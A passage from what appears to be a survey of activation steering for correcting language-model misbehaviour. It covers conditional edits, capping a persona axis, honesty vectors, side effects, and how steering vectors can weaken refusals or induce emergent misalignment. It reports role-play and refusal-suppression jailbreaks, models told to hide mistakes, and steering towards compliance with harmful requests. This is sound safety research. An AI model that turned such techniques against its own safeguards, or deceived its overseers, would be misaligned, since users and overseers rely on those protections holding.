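The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With c = (0, 1), it is about 0.32 for (3, 1) and 0.8 for (3, 4), so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the edit only for (3, 4).

According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST makes this comparison in the earlier layers, where its developers found the most reliable signals, and only while the model processes the prompt, which saves computation. Once triggered, the edit stays on for the whole reply. Such a test could catch a request for weapon instructions, but it would probably miss the refund agent's mistake, because the customer's request is harmless and the error begins in the agent's own output.

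CAST is also very sensitive to its settings. An operator has to choose the layer, the threshold and whether similarity above or below the threshold triggers the edit. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with every model tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, the problems mostly fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that the test often failed to trigger, especially on Gemma 2 2B. Both papers propose competing methods, so their versions of CAST may not be the best possible, but their results show that a poorly set threshold can make CAST edit too often or too rarely.

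A gentler design scales the edit by a probe's output, so uncertain cases get a weak edit. *GAPS* (2026) describes Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering as working this way. This makes the operator less dependent on a single threshold, but the probe must still identify harmful cases correctly.

### Editing only some tokens

A finer approach decides separately for each token. The edit becomes

$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\, a v$$

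where m is 1 for tokens that receive the edit and 0 for the rest. *A Coin Flip Per Token* sets m at random, so that each token has the same chance of an edit. This limits the damage to fluency, but it also spends edits on tokens that don't need them. Ordinary instructions seem to work more selectively. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that prompting a model can change its activations strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others.

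Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tested two ways of choosing the tokens. One edits those with the smallest component along the desired direction, using a threshold set so that a fixed share of tokens receives the edit. The other adds a memory. It sets the probability of editing token t to

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here e is how far the current token falls short of a target, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p₀ and the two κ values are settings. A sustained drift therefore attracts more edits than a brief dip.

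With the memory rule, editing about half the tokens produced 89% to 92% of the full effect when the aim was to make text fearful or sad. The researchers measured text quality in a separate test, which steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it followed ordinary instructions. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a sharp rise usually means less fluent writing. The last column shows how often GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, preferred the edited reply to an unedited one:

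| Tokens edited | Perplexity | Edited reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, smallest component | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, with memory | 23.9 | 56.2% |

Choosing tokens carefully avoided nearly all the loss of fluency. However, the 89% to 92% figure comes from the emotion tests, so the table doesn't show that the same edits kept as much of their effect on toxicity.

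### Capping the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied capping to the drift described earlier. They used 275 roles, such as editor and jester, to build a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from the others it can play. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A language model judged whether each reply was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that were. They also collected replies from each model behaving normally.

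The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the normal replies minus the average over the roles that the model played fully, computed separately at each layer. A larger component along it means the model is closer to its usual character. The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, without specifying which was the assistant. That direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants, and it was similar to the axis in all three models they studied.

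Adding the axis to activations confirmed that it affects behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, the unedited model answered that Alibaba had developed it. After an edit away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. Edits towards the assistant end made models less likely to comply with attacks that told them to play a harmful character. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

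To set the cap, Lu and colleagues measured the component along the axis in 912,000 replies and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average for the model's normal replies, so some ordinary activations probably fall below the floor and are edited slightly.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71). The software applied the cap at every token.

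On 1,100 role-play attacks, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores held steady on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings even improved them slightly. This is a good result for a method that needs no training, but the researchers chose the settings using the same attacks and benchmarks, so results on new ones may be somewhat worse. The attacks originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them successful.

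Lu and colleagues also replayed four conversations with the cap in place, keeping the user's messages the same:

- In one, the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. The capped model accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.
- In another, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. The original Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged appropriately and did not reinforce the delusion.
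- A third user was withdrawing from other people. The original Qwen promised to be with them forever, while the capped one offered support and encouraged contact with others.
- In the last, a distressed user told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and the original model endorsed the idea. The capped model recognised the signs of serious distress.

These replays suggest that capping can help with drift, which resampling the latest reply doesn't correct. However, each user message after the first was written in response to the original model's replies, so the replays can't show how a conversation would have developed if the user had been reading the capped model's replies from the start.

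The researchers state several other limits. They tested only open models, none of which were frontier models or reasoned before answering. The simulated users in the drift experiments may not behave like real people. Their set of roles is incomplete, and character traits are hard to score. The assistant character may not correspond to a single linear direction, and some of it may be stored in the weights and not appear in the activations.

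### Caps in other languages

Lu and colleagues built the axis and the cap from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the construction for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, with fewer roles and questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of the difference.

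They then compared the model's normal state in each language with the English cap, averaged over the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. English was above the cap and the other 30 languages were below it. Languages with the least text on the web tended to be furthest below. A cap meant to catch unusual behaviour in English would therefore edit normal replies in Swahili.

Yoo and colleagues measured activations but did not generate text with the cap in place, so they don't show whether these extra edits make replies worse. They did test ordinary addition, using a role-play attack in nine languages. Strong edits towards the assistant end reduced the share of clearly harmful replies from 51.1% to 22.9%. At that strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis, though the language's own axis did better by 1.8 percentage points at a weaker setting. This suggests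 that an operator can often reuse the English axis but should set the cap separately for each language. The researchers used machine translations that no native speaker had checked, and they ran the steering tests only on Qwen.

### Safe answers that lose coherence

An edit can also eliminate unsafe answers by making the text worse. Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (*SAFESTEER*, 2025) built a separate vector for each category of harm by subtracting average activations on unsafe text from those on safe text. They added the vector at every token to the attention part of a single layer, usually layer 14 of 32. They wanted the model to reply safely on the same topic instead of refusing. Such a reply would suit a character in a crime game, for example.

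They tried two sources of safe text. One was harmless counterparts to the harmful questions, which GPT-4 wrote, and the other was a collection of general instructions. The table shows their best results for Llama 3 8B. A reward model scored coherence, typically from 0 to 4:

| Category | Unsafe answers | Coherence, matched safe text | Coherence, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 2.45 → 1.44 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
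| Hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 2.97 → 1.87 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | 80% → 0% | 2.93 → 1.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

Unsafe answers fell to zero in all three categories with both matched text and general instructions, but matched text reduced coherence by a third or more. A reply that makes little sense is unlikely to contain usable instructions, so part of the drop in unsafe answers with matched text may come from broken output. Coherence was much better with general instructions, which is surprising because matched examples should isolate the harm more cleanly. The study doesn't establish why.

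The method worked less well on Llama 2 7B, where unsafe answers about adult content fell only from 70% to 60%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it isn't good enough to be a system's only safety filter.

### Steering reasoning models

Reasoning models can produce harmful text in their reasoning and still refuse in the final answer. This matters whenever users can read the reasoning or the operator stores it. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored both the reasoning and the final answer against 20 safety principles, on topics such as physical harm and privacy, and built a steering vector for each principle.

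Their method edits only for the principles that seem relevant. For each principle k, the software measures the distance from the current activation to the average for safe examples and to the average for unsafe ones. If the activation is closer to the unsafe average by more than a margin δ, the software adds that principle's vector:

$$h' = h + a \sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\|h - \mu_k^{\text{safe}}\| - \|h - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}\| > \delta\,\right] v_k$$

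The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a harmless question should leave the activation unchanged. For a request for help with fraud, the method might add the vectors for financial harm and legal compliance.

They tested three small open models on prompts held out from the sources used to build the vectors ("familiar") and on prompts from other sources ("new"). These are the numbers of outputs that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm on some principle:

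| Prompts | Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| Familiar | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| Familiar | MiMo 7B | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| New | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| New | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| New | MiMo 7B | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Steering reduced unsafe outputs in every case, but a large share of them remained. It worked about as well on the new prompts, so the vectors represent more than the quirks of one data set. The 7B DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general tests, while MiMo lost more.

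The relevance test mattered a good deal. In a separate comparison, the full method cut the 1.5B model's unsafe rate from 60% to 15%, but adding all 20 vectors to every prompt cut it only to 55%. For the 7B model, the rate fell from 80% to 40% with the test and to 55% without it. All these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests the prompt set was small, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

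The best version made a single edit in the last layer, as the model finished reading the prompt. Because no later layers process the edit, it presumably works mainly by changing how the output begins. This would fit what Qi and colleagues found, that the first few tokens largely determine whether a reply is harmful. Repeating the edit over the first part of the output made the 1.5B model less safe. It sometimes made the 7B model write broken text, which the judge could still score as safe.

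### Restoring honesty

Herbster and colleagues compared fixed addition with two edits that act only on tokens below a boundary m, which a probe learns from the honest and dishonest examples. One moves the component along v to a target s within the honest range. The other reflects it across the boundary, so that its distance above m equals its previous distance below:

$$\text{Target:} \quad h' = h + (s - h \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{Mirror:} \quad h' = h + 2a(m - h \cdot v)\,v$$

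With v = (0, 1), m = 2, s = 5 and a = 1, the target edit changes the activation (3, 1) to (3, 5), and the mirror edit changes it to (3, 3). Both leave (3, 4) unchanged. The mirror edit makes only a small change to activations just below the boundary.

In the main test, instructions told the model to conceal its mistakes. A judge rated the honesty of Llama 3.3 70B at about 23 out of 100 with those instructions and about 93 with honest ones. The three edits raised the lower score to between 62 and 77. In five-turn conversations, all three kept the model honest, but fixed addition made it repeat itself most and the mirror edit least.

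The edits differed most in their effect on ordinary tasks. At the strength chosen for honesty, a judge preferred the edited model's replies to the original's about 42% of the time with the mirror edit, where 50% would mean no loss. With fixed addition or the target edit, the judge preferred them only about 9% of the time. On this model, ordinary text often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target edit changed the activations of many tokens unrelated to lying.

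The same vector also worked outside the setting that produced it. On MASK, a test that pressures models to lie, the target edit raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror edit raised it to 75.5%. In a game where some players must deceive the rest, applying the target edit to the deceivers raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95%, and applying the mirror edit raised it to 80%.

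The most demanding test used a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after further training on risky financial advice, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Its MASK score had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%. Herbster and colleagues applied the honesty vector they had taken from the original model, and the score rose to 79.4% with the target edit and 74.6% with the mirror edit. An operator could therefore prepare a vector from a trusted model and use it on later versions, at least if further training has not changed them much more than it changed this copy.

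The target edit scored higher but harmed this model's performance on ordinary tasks far more, so the mirror edit looks like the better choice in practice. Further training had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and the edits reduced it only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

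## Reliability and side effects of activation edits

An activation edit may fail to produce the intended behaviour, or it may work on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. Even an edit that works on all inputs may change other behaviour. For example, a vector that kept the refund agent to a single order might stop working when customers write in Spanish, or might make the agent refuse refunds it should approve. An operator has to test for each of these problems separately.

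### Intended effect and combined side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares 23 methods on two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen edit activations, and the other four are prompting or fine-tuning baselines. Its benchmark, SteerScope, tests how well each method brings a given concept into the model's replies, for up to 500 concepts.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect by having a language model score, from 0 to 2, how clearly each reply expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects: relevance to the request, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, attack success rate, and false refusals. The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

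The researchers combine the side effects into one composite score. For each metric j, they subtract the score at strength a from the score without the edit and divide by the metric's range, $s_j$:

$$\text{composite}(a) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(a)}{s_j}$$

The composite averages the changes in eleven metrics, reversing the sign for those where lower is better, such as attack success rate. A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

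On both models, no activation method achieved a stronger intended effect than prompt steering without a larger composite side effect. Prompt steering adds an instruction, written by another language model, to include the concept. A-PSR, an all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, was among the strongest activation methods. It learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

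A-PSR had a stronger effect than prompting but did more damage, so the choice between them depends on whether the stronger effect is worth the extra damage. An operator can also adjust the strength of an edit continuously, which is hard to do with an instruction.

The result holds up well when the eleven metrics have different weights. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of the draws, no method beat prompt steering on both the intended effect and the composite. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

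An average can hide a serious problem. A composite of 0.05 could mean that all eleven metrics worsened by five points, or that the attack success rate rose by 55 points while the other ten stayed the same. Improvements on some metrics also offset losses on others. The methods' rankings differed from metric to metric, and the ranking by false refusals had little or no relation to most of the other rankings. An operator correcting unsafe behaviour should therefore look at the safety metrics separately.

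Methods that learn the edit by gradient-based training generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute it directly, for example as the difference between two averages (see the previous section). The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the simpler methods, because every single-layer edit used layer 20 and the best layer can vary a good deal. Layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model but more than three-quarters of the way through the smaller one. The 23 methods also did not include activation capping, a milder edit.

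### What concept expression leaves out

SteerScope's measure of the intended effect is only partial evidence that an edit can correct misbehaviour. SteerScope instructs its judge to consider only whether the concept is present, and to ignore grammar and logical coherence. A refund agent steered towards "caution" could get the top score by writing about caution while it refunded all twelve orders. Showing that an edit corrects the agent requires a test of its actions.

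The concepts also differ from most corrections because they can be unrelated to the request. Adding an unrelated concept to an answer about tax makes the answer less relevant, so some of the measured damage comes from the task itself. An edit that makes an agent follow its instructions more closely might do less of this kind of damage.

The judge's scores are also rather noisy. In an earlier study that used the same judge and scoring instructions, its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between different people. Averages over thousands of replies can still be reliable, but small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

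### Resistance during a reply

An edit can also lose some of its effect partway through a reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returned to its task while the researchers were still steering it away. They asked models to explain everyday subjects and pushed the models' activations towards an unrelated concept at every token. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features.

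In one case, a model steered towards body positions was asked how to calculate a probability. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a mostly relevant explanation. A judge scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75. The second contained an odd reference to optics, so the steering still had some effect.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in under 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 replies without steering. The figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss replies in which a model drifts back to the subject without saying so. Llama 3.3 70B also differs from the smaller models in training and design, so these results don't show that size caused the difference.

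McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model was responding to the steering or to its own off-topic text. When they gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those attempts worked. With steering, it tried only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those attempts worked. Off-topic text therefore seems to trigger most attempts, and steering makes them rarer and less successful.

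A steered model may return to the subject and stay on it for different reasons. On-topic text tends to lead to more on-topic text, but this explained only about half of the improvement after a restart. The model's own text after a correction helped 2.1 times as much as an on-topic passage of the same length under the same steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, which suggests that these features contribute to restarts.

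The share of replies that restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8% when the researchers added an instruction to notice and stop any drift off topic. An operator who combines such an instruction with a corrective edit may therefore weaken the edit if the edit pushes the model towards text that does not fit the request.

These results don't show that models resist attempts to make them safer, because every edit in the main experiment was irrelevant to the task and the model was right to return to it. A refusal, by contrast, is a relevant reply to a harmful request, and limiting a refund to one order fits the customer's message. Resistance seems more likely when the context supports the misbehaviour. If a misleading note in the customer's file calls for twelve refunds, the model might drift back to that plan despite the vector. Nobody has tested this case, but the possibility is a reason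 to judge the whole reply or task and not only the first few sentences.

### New languages and few examples

Yang and colleagues tested edits on new inputs by giving the models matching requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They used only text concepts and kept each edit's strength fixed. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B on 2-point scales, with English first and the average of the other languages second. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate the edit from a description of the concept.

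| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The intended effect hardly changed between languages, but the simple difference of averages did more than twice as much damage outside English as in English. An operator who checked only for the concept would miss this damage. Of the 13 methods with a clear enough effect to compare, 11 reduced relevance more outside English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

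The larger model performed better. The researchers also calculated how much of each method's improvement in English carried over to the other languages, using a combined score that is zero if concept expression, relevance or fluency is zero. The difference of averages kept 46% of its improvement on the 2B model and 88% on the 9B model. Prompt steering kept 100% and 95%, and A-PSR kept 92% and 96%. A good learned edit can therefore transfer about as well as an instruction, at least between these languages.

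Edits also vary in how many examples they need, which matters to an operator who has seen a new failure only a few times. With the full 144 labelled examples per concept, A-PSR improved the combined score in English more than prompt steering did. In a separate test with 24 examples, it scored lower than prompt steering on both models (0.63 against 0.79, and 0.91 against 1.06). HyperSteer and the difference of averages kept more of their full effect with only a few examples, although the full effect of the latter was weak.

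### Overlap with the refusal direction

A steering vector can weaken a model's refusals even when it wasn't designed to. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, with the requests sent alone and combined with two simple attacks. One dictated the reply's opening sentence, and the other forbade apologies and refusals.

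Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points without an attack and often above 30 with one. A safety test that uses only plain harmful requests could therefore miss most of the damage.

The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

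The researchers explain the pattern by the angle between each steering vector and the refusal direction. They estimate the refusal direction by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the steering vector is v = (−0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of −0.6. Adding v with a strength of 2 changes an activation by (−1.2, 1.6). The first component moves the activation away from refusal by 1.2, and the second produces the rest of the vector's effect. A vector with a positive similarity would strengthen refusal.

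In five of the six models, this similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in how much they changed the success of the attack that dictates an opening. In the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained 2%. The larger Qwen models were also more sensitive to the similarity. For Qwen2.5 32B, the fitted line implies that a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise attack success by 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal. For Llama 2 7B, the difference is about 4 points. Judging by the published p-values, each line was fitted to only about nine vectors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

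If the overlap causes the damage, removing it from the vector should help:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

In the example, this gives v′ = (0, 0.8), which no longer changes the component along r. The repair differs from removing the refusal direction from the model's activations, which would suppress refusal. Li and colleagues found that the repair reduced the average change in attack success, but only by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. For Qwen2.5 14B under the dictated-opening attack, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

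A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts the damage much better than it explains it. One possible reason is that refusal depends on several directions, and a vector that overlaps with the main one tends to overlap with others too. Another is that later layers can recreate the removed component. In either case, an operator can't assume that a vector at right angles to the refusal direction is safe.

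### Learning which component to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the harmful component instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Their method is also called CAST, but it has no connection with the conditional steering method of that name described earlier. It still removes a single direction, r, from the steering vector, and chooses r by solving

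$$\min_r \; L_{\text{safety}}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}}(r) \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}}(r) \le 0$$

The safety loss measures how much steering lowers the probability of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", on harmful requests. The effect loss measures how far the repaired vector's output differs from the original vector's, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. The last condition prevents an increase in refusals on harmless requests. The software adjusts r step by step and gives a condition more weight whenever the current solution violates it.

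They tested the method on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. There were seven attack settings, three of them with attacks that the method had not seen during training. The table shows the average success rate, with the worst case in brackets:

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
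| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction undid nearly all the damage, and on the Qwen models it made attacks less successful than they were without steering. The repaired vectors must therefore add some refusal, which the safety loss rewards. On average, they kept all of the intended effect on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 88% of it on Qwen2.5 14B.

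The two limits on side effects were essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 percentage points, which would make attacks fail simply because the model refuses too much. With both limits in place, false refusals did not rise on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the repaired vectors caused up to about 4 percentage points more refusals than the originals.

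Removing more directions didn't help much. In a test with one vector on Qwen2.5 7B, removing one direction lowered attack success by 6.8 points. Removing two lowered it by 8.7 points but more than halved the intended effect, and removing four or eight gave no better protection than removing one.

This repair is promising, but it needs a set of harmful requests to train on and has to be repeated for each vector and model. The study used only behaviours that respond strongly to steering, so the harmful component may be harder to separate from a weaker vector. The method also protects only against the losses its developers chose to measure.

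### Forecasting side effects

Edits can change many behaviours besides refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and explanation depth. They kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built to change, and measured how each affected all the other behaviours. This took about 128,000 steered replies for each of three models.

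Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. These changes were typically small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but the largest exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular vectors rather than from disturbing the model in general.

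About 64% of the variation in side effects lay along a single dimension, from shorter replies to longer, more elaborate ones. A vector that makes the refund agent show more initiative might therefore also make it explain more. After the researchers removed this dimension, roughly half of the significant side effects remained, including some that affected safety.

Developers sometimes check for side effects by comparing the directions of two steering vectors. Ong and colleagues found that the best such comparison explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the similarity score is the same whichever vector is applied, but the side effects often differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to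 26% had effects with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure can correctly predict both effects in those pairs.

Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much it changed refusals, which conflicts with the strong relationship that Li and colleagues report. The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, since both studies included Qwen2.5 7B, but the tests were quite different. Li and colleagues measured unsafe answers under attack, whereas Ong and colleagues used more vectors and scored refusals on a mixture of everyday and borderline requests. A vector that points away from refusal is still worth treating as a warning, but low similarity does not show that a vector is safe.

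Their own forecast follows the edit through the network, using only ordinary, unsteered replies:

1. At a later layer, train a probe $r_j$ that recognises each behaviour j.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where the edit will enter.
3. Multiply the steering vector $v_i$ by W to estimate how the edit will look at the later layer.
4. Compare the result with each probe.

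The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Unlike cosine similarity, this formula gives a different value when i and j are swapped, because it represents the steered behaviour with a vector and the affected behaviour with a probe.

Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, the forecast correctly identified whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It needed only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered replies. It was less good at predicting which changes would be largest, and knowing which behaviours tend to change under steering in general worked better for that. Since 22% to 32% of even its strongest predictions were wrong about the direction, the forecast is best used to decide what to test first.

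### Vectors from misaligned models

An edit can also make a model broadly harmful. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which is known to cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added the average to the original model's activations while it processed each request and generated the first few tokens.

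The table shows the share of replies to one set of harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

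In all six models, steering produced more harmful replies than the fine-tuning that supplied the vector. The steered replies also contained less irrelevant code, so they may be more useful to someone with harmful aims. On Qwen3.5 27B, vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice had a similar effect.

The source of a steering vector matters. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase, so this result doesn't show that steering is inherently unsafe. Conversely, Herbster and colleagues used an honesty vector from a trusted model to improve a misaligned copy. An operator who reuses vectors from elsewhere should therefore know how they were made, and should test the model with the edit switched on, since tests of the unedited model will not reveal the problem.

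A test that counts only harmful replies can be misleading when the edit is strong. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of an edit on Qwen3.5 27B, harmful replies rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count. Tests should therefore report how many replies remain usable as well as how many are harmful.

### Choosing a less damaging edit

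Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce side effects by changing the route of the edit. Many different changes to an activation can bring it equally close to the steering direction, and some disturb the model more than others. If h is the original activation and x the edited one, they measure the damage as

$$J(x) = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h)$$

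Here Σ is the average of $hh^\top$ over activations from ordinary text. It penalizes changes more along directions that the model uses heavily. For example, suppose each activation consists of two unrelated numbers whose average squares are 9 and 1. Changing the first number by 1 then carries a penalty of 9, while changing the second by 1 carries a penalty of 1.

Their method, COAST, works in three steps:

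1. Choose the cosine similarity that the edited activation should have with the steering direction.
2. Rotate the activation by the shortest route until it reaches that similarity, keeping its length the same.
3. Move it in small steps that reduce J, without changing its length or the similarity.

With only two numbers, the third step would have almost no freedom, but real activations have thousands, so many choices remain.

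The damage measure seems to predict lost ability. On Qwen2.5 14B, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six standard tests. COAST was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary addition at the same steering success, and it slowed generation by only 0.9% to 4%.

Most of that advantage seems to come from the rotation in the second step. When Nguyen and colleagues compared COAST with rotation alone on four models, average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points and steering success by at most 2.1, with neither method consistently ahead. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit by rotating activations instead of adding to them, without estimating Σ.

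The COAST experiments steered models towards complying with harmful requests, so they don't show how well the method corrects misbehaviour. But they show that an edit can sharply reduce refusals while barely changing scores on knowledge and reasoning tests. Good scores on those tests are therefore no evidence that a corrective edit has left the model's refusals intact.

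## Direct comparisons and combined methods

Researchers have mostly tested resampling and activation editing separately, on different models and different failures, so nobody can rank them by comparing published success rates. A fair comparison would need to meet five conditions:

- **The same model**, with the same sampling settings.
- **The same failures.** Occasional lapses suit resampling and persistent tendencies suit editing, so the choice of test prompts can decide the result.
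- **The same detector**, available to both methods.
- **The same computation**, including the work of building the vector or training the scorer.
- **Side effects measured on both sides.** Resampling can also make replies worse, for example by favouring drafts that a reward model overrates.

The detector is the easiest factor to overlook in a comparison. Suppose half of a model's drafts are bad, and an edit reduces that share to 20%. If a detector misses 10% of bad drafts and never rejects a good one, resampling alone leaves 9% of accepted outputs bad, compared with 20% for the edit alone. Using the same detector to check the edited model's drafts lowers the share to 2.4%, and takes about 1.2 drafts per accepted output instead of the 1.8 needed with resampling alone. A good experiment would therefore test no correction, resampling alone, the edit alone, and both together. It would also measure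 the detector's miss rate again on the edited model's drafts, because an edit may change the kinds of mistake the model makes.

None of the comparisons below meets all five conditions. SteerScope compares edits with prompting, and the comparison of backtracking with circuit breakers involves two retrained models.

### Editing compared with best-of-n and guided decoding

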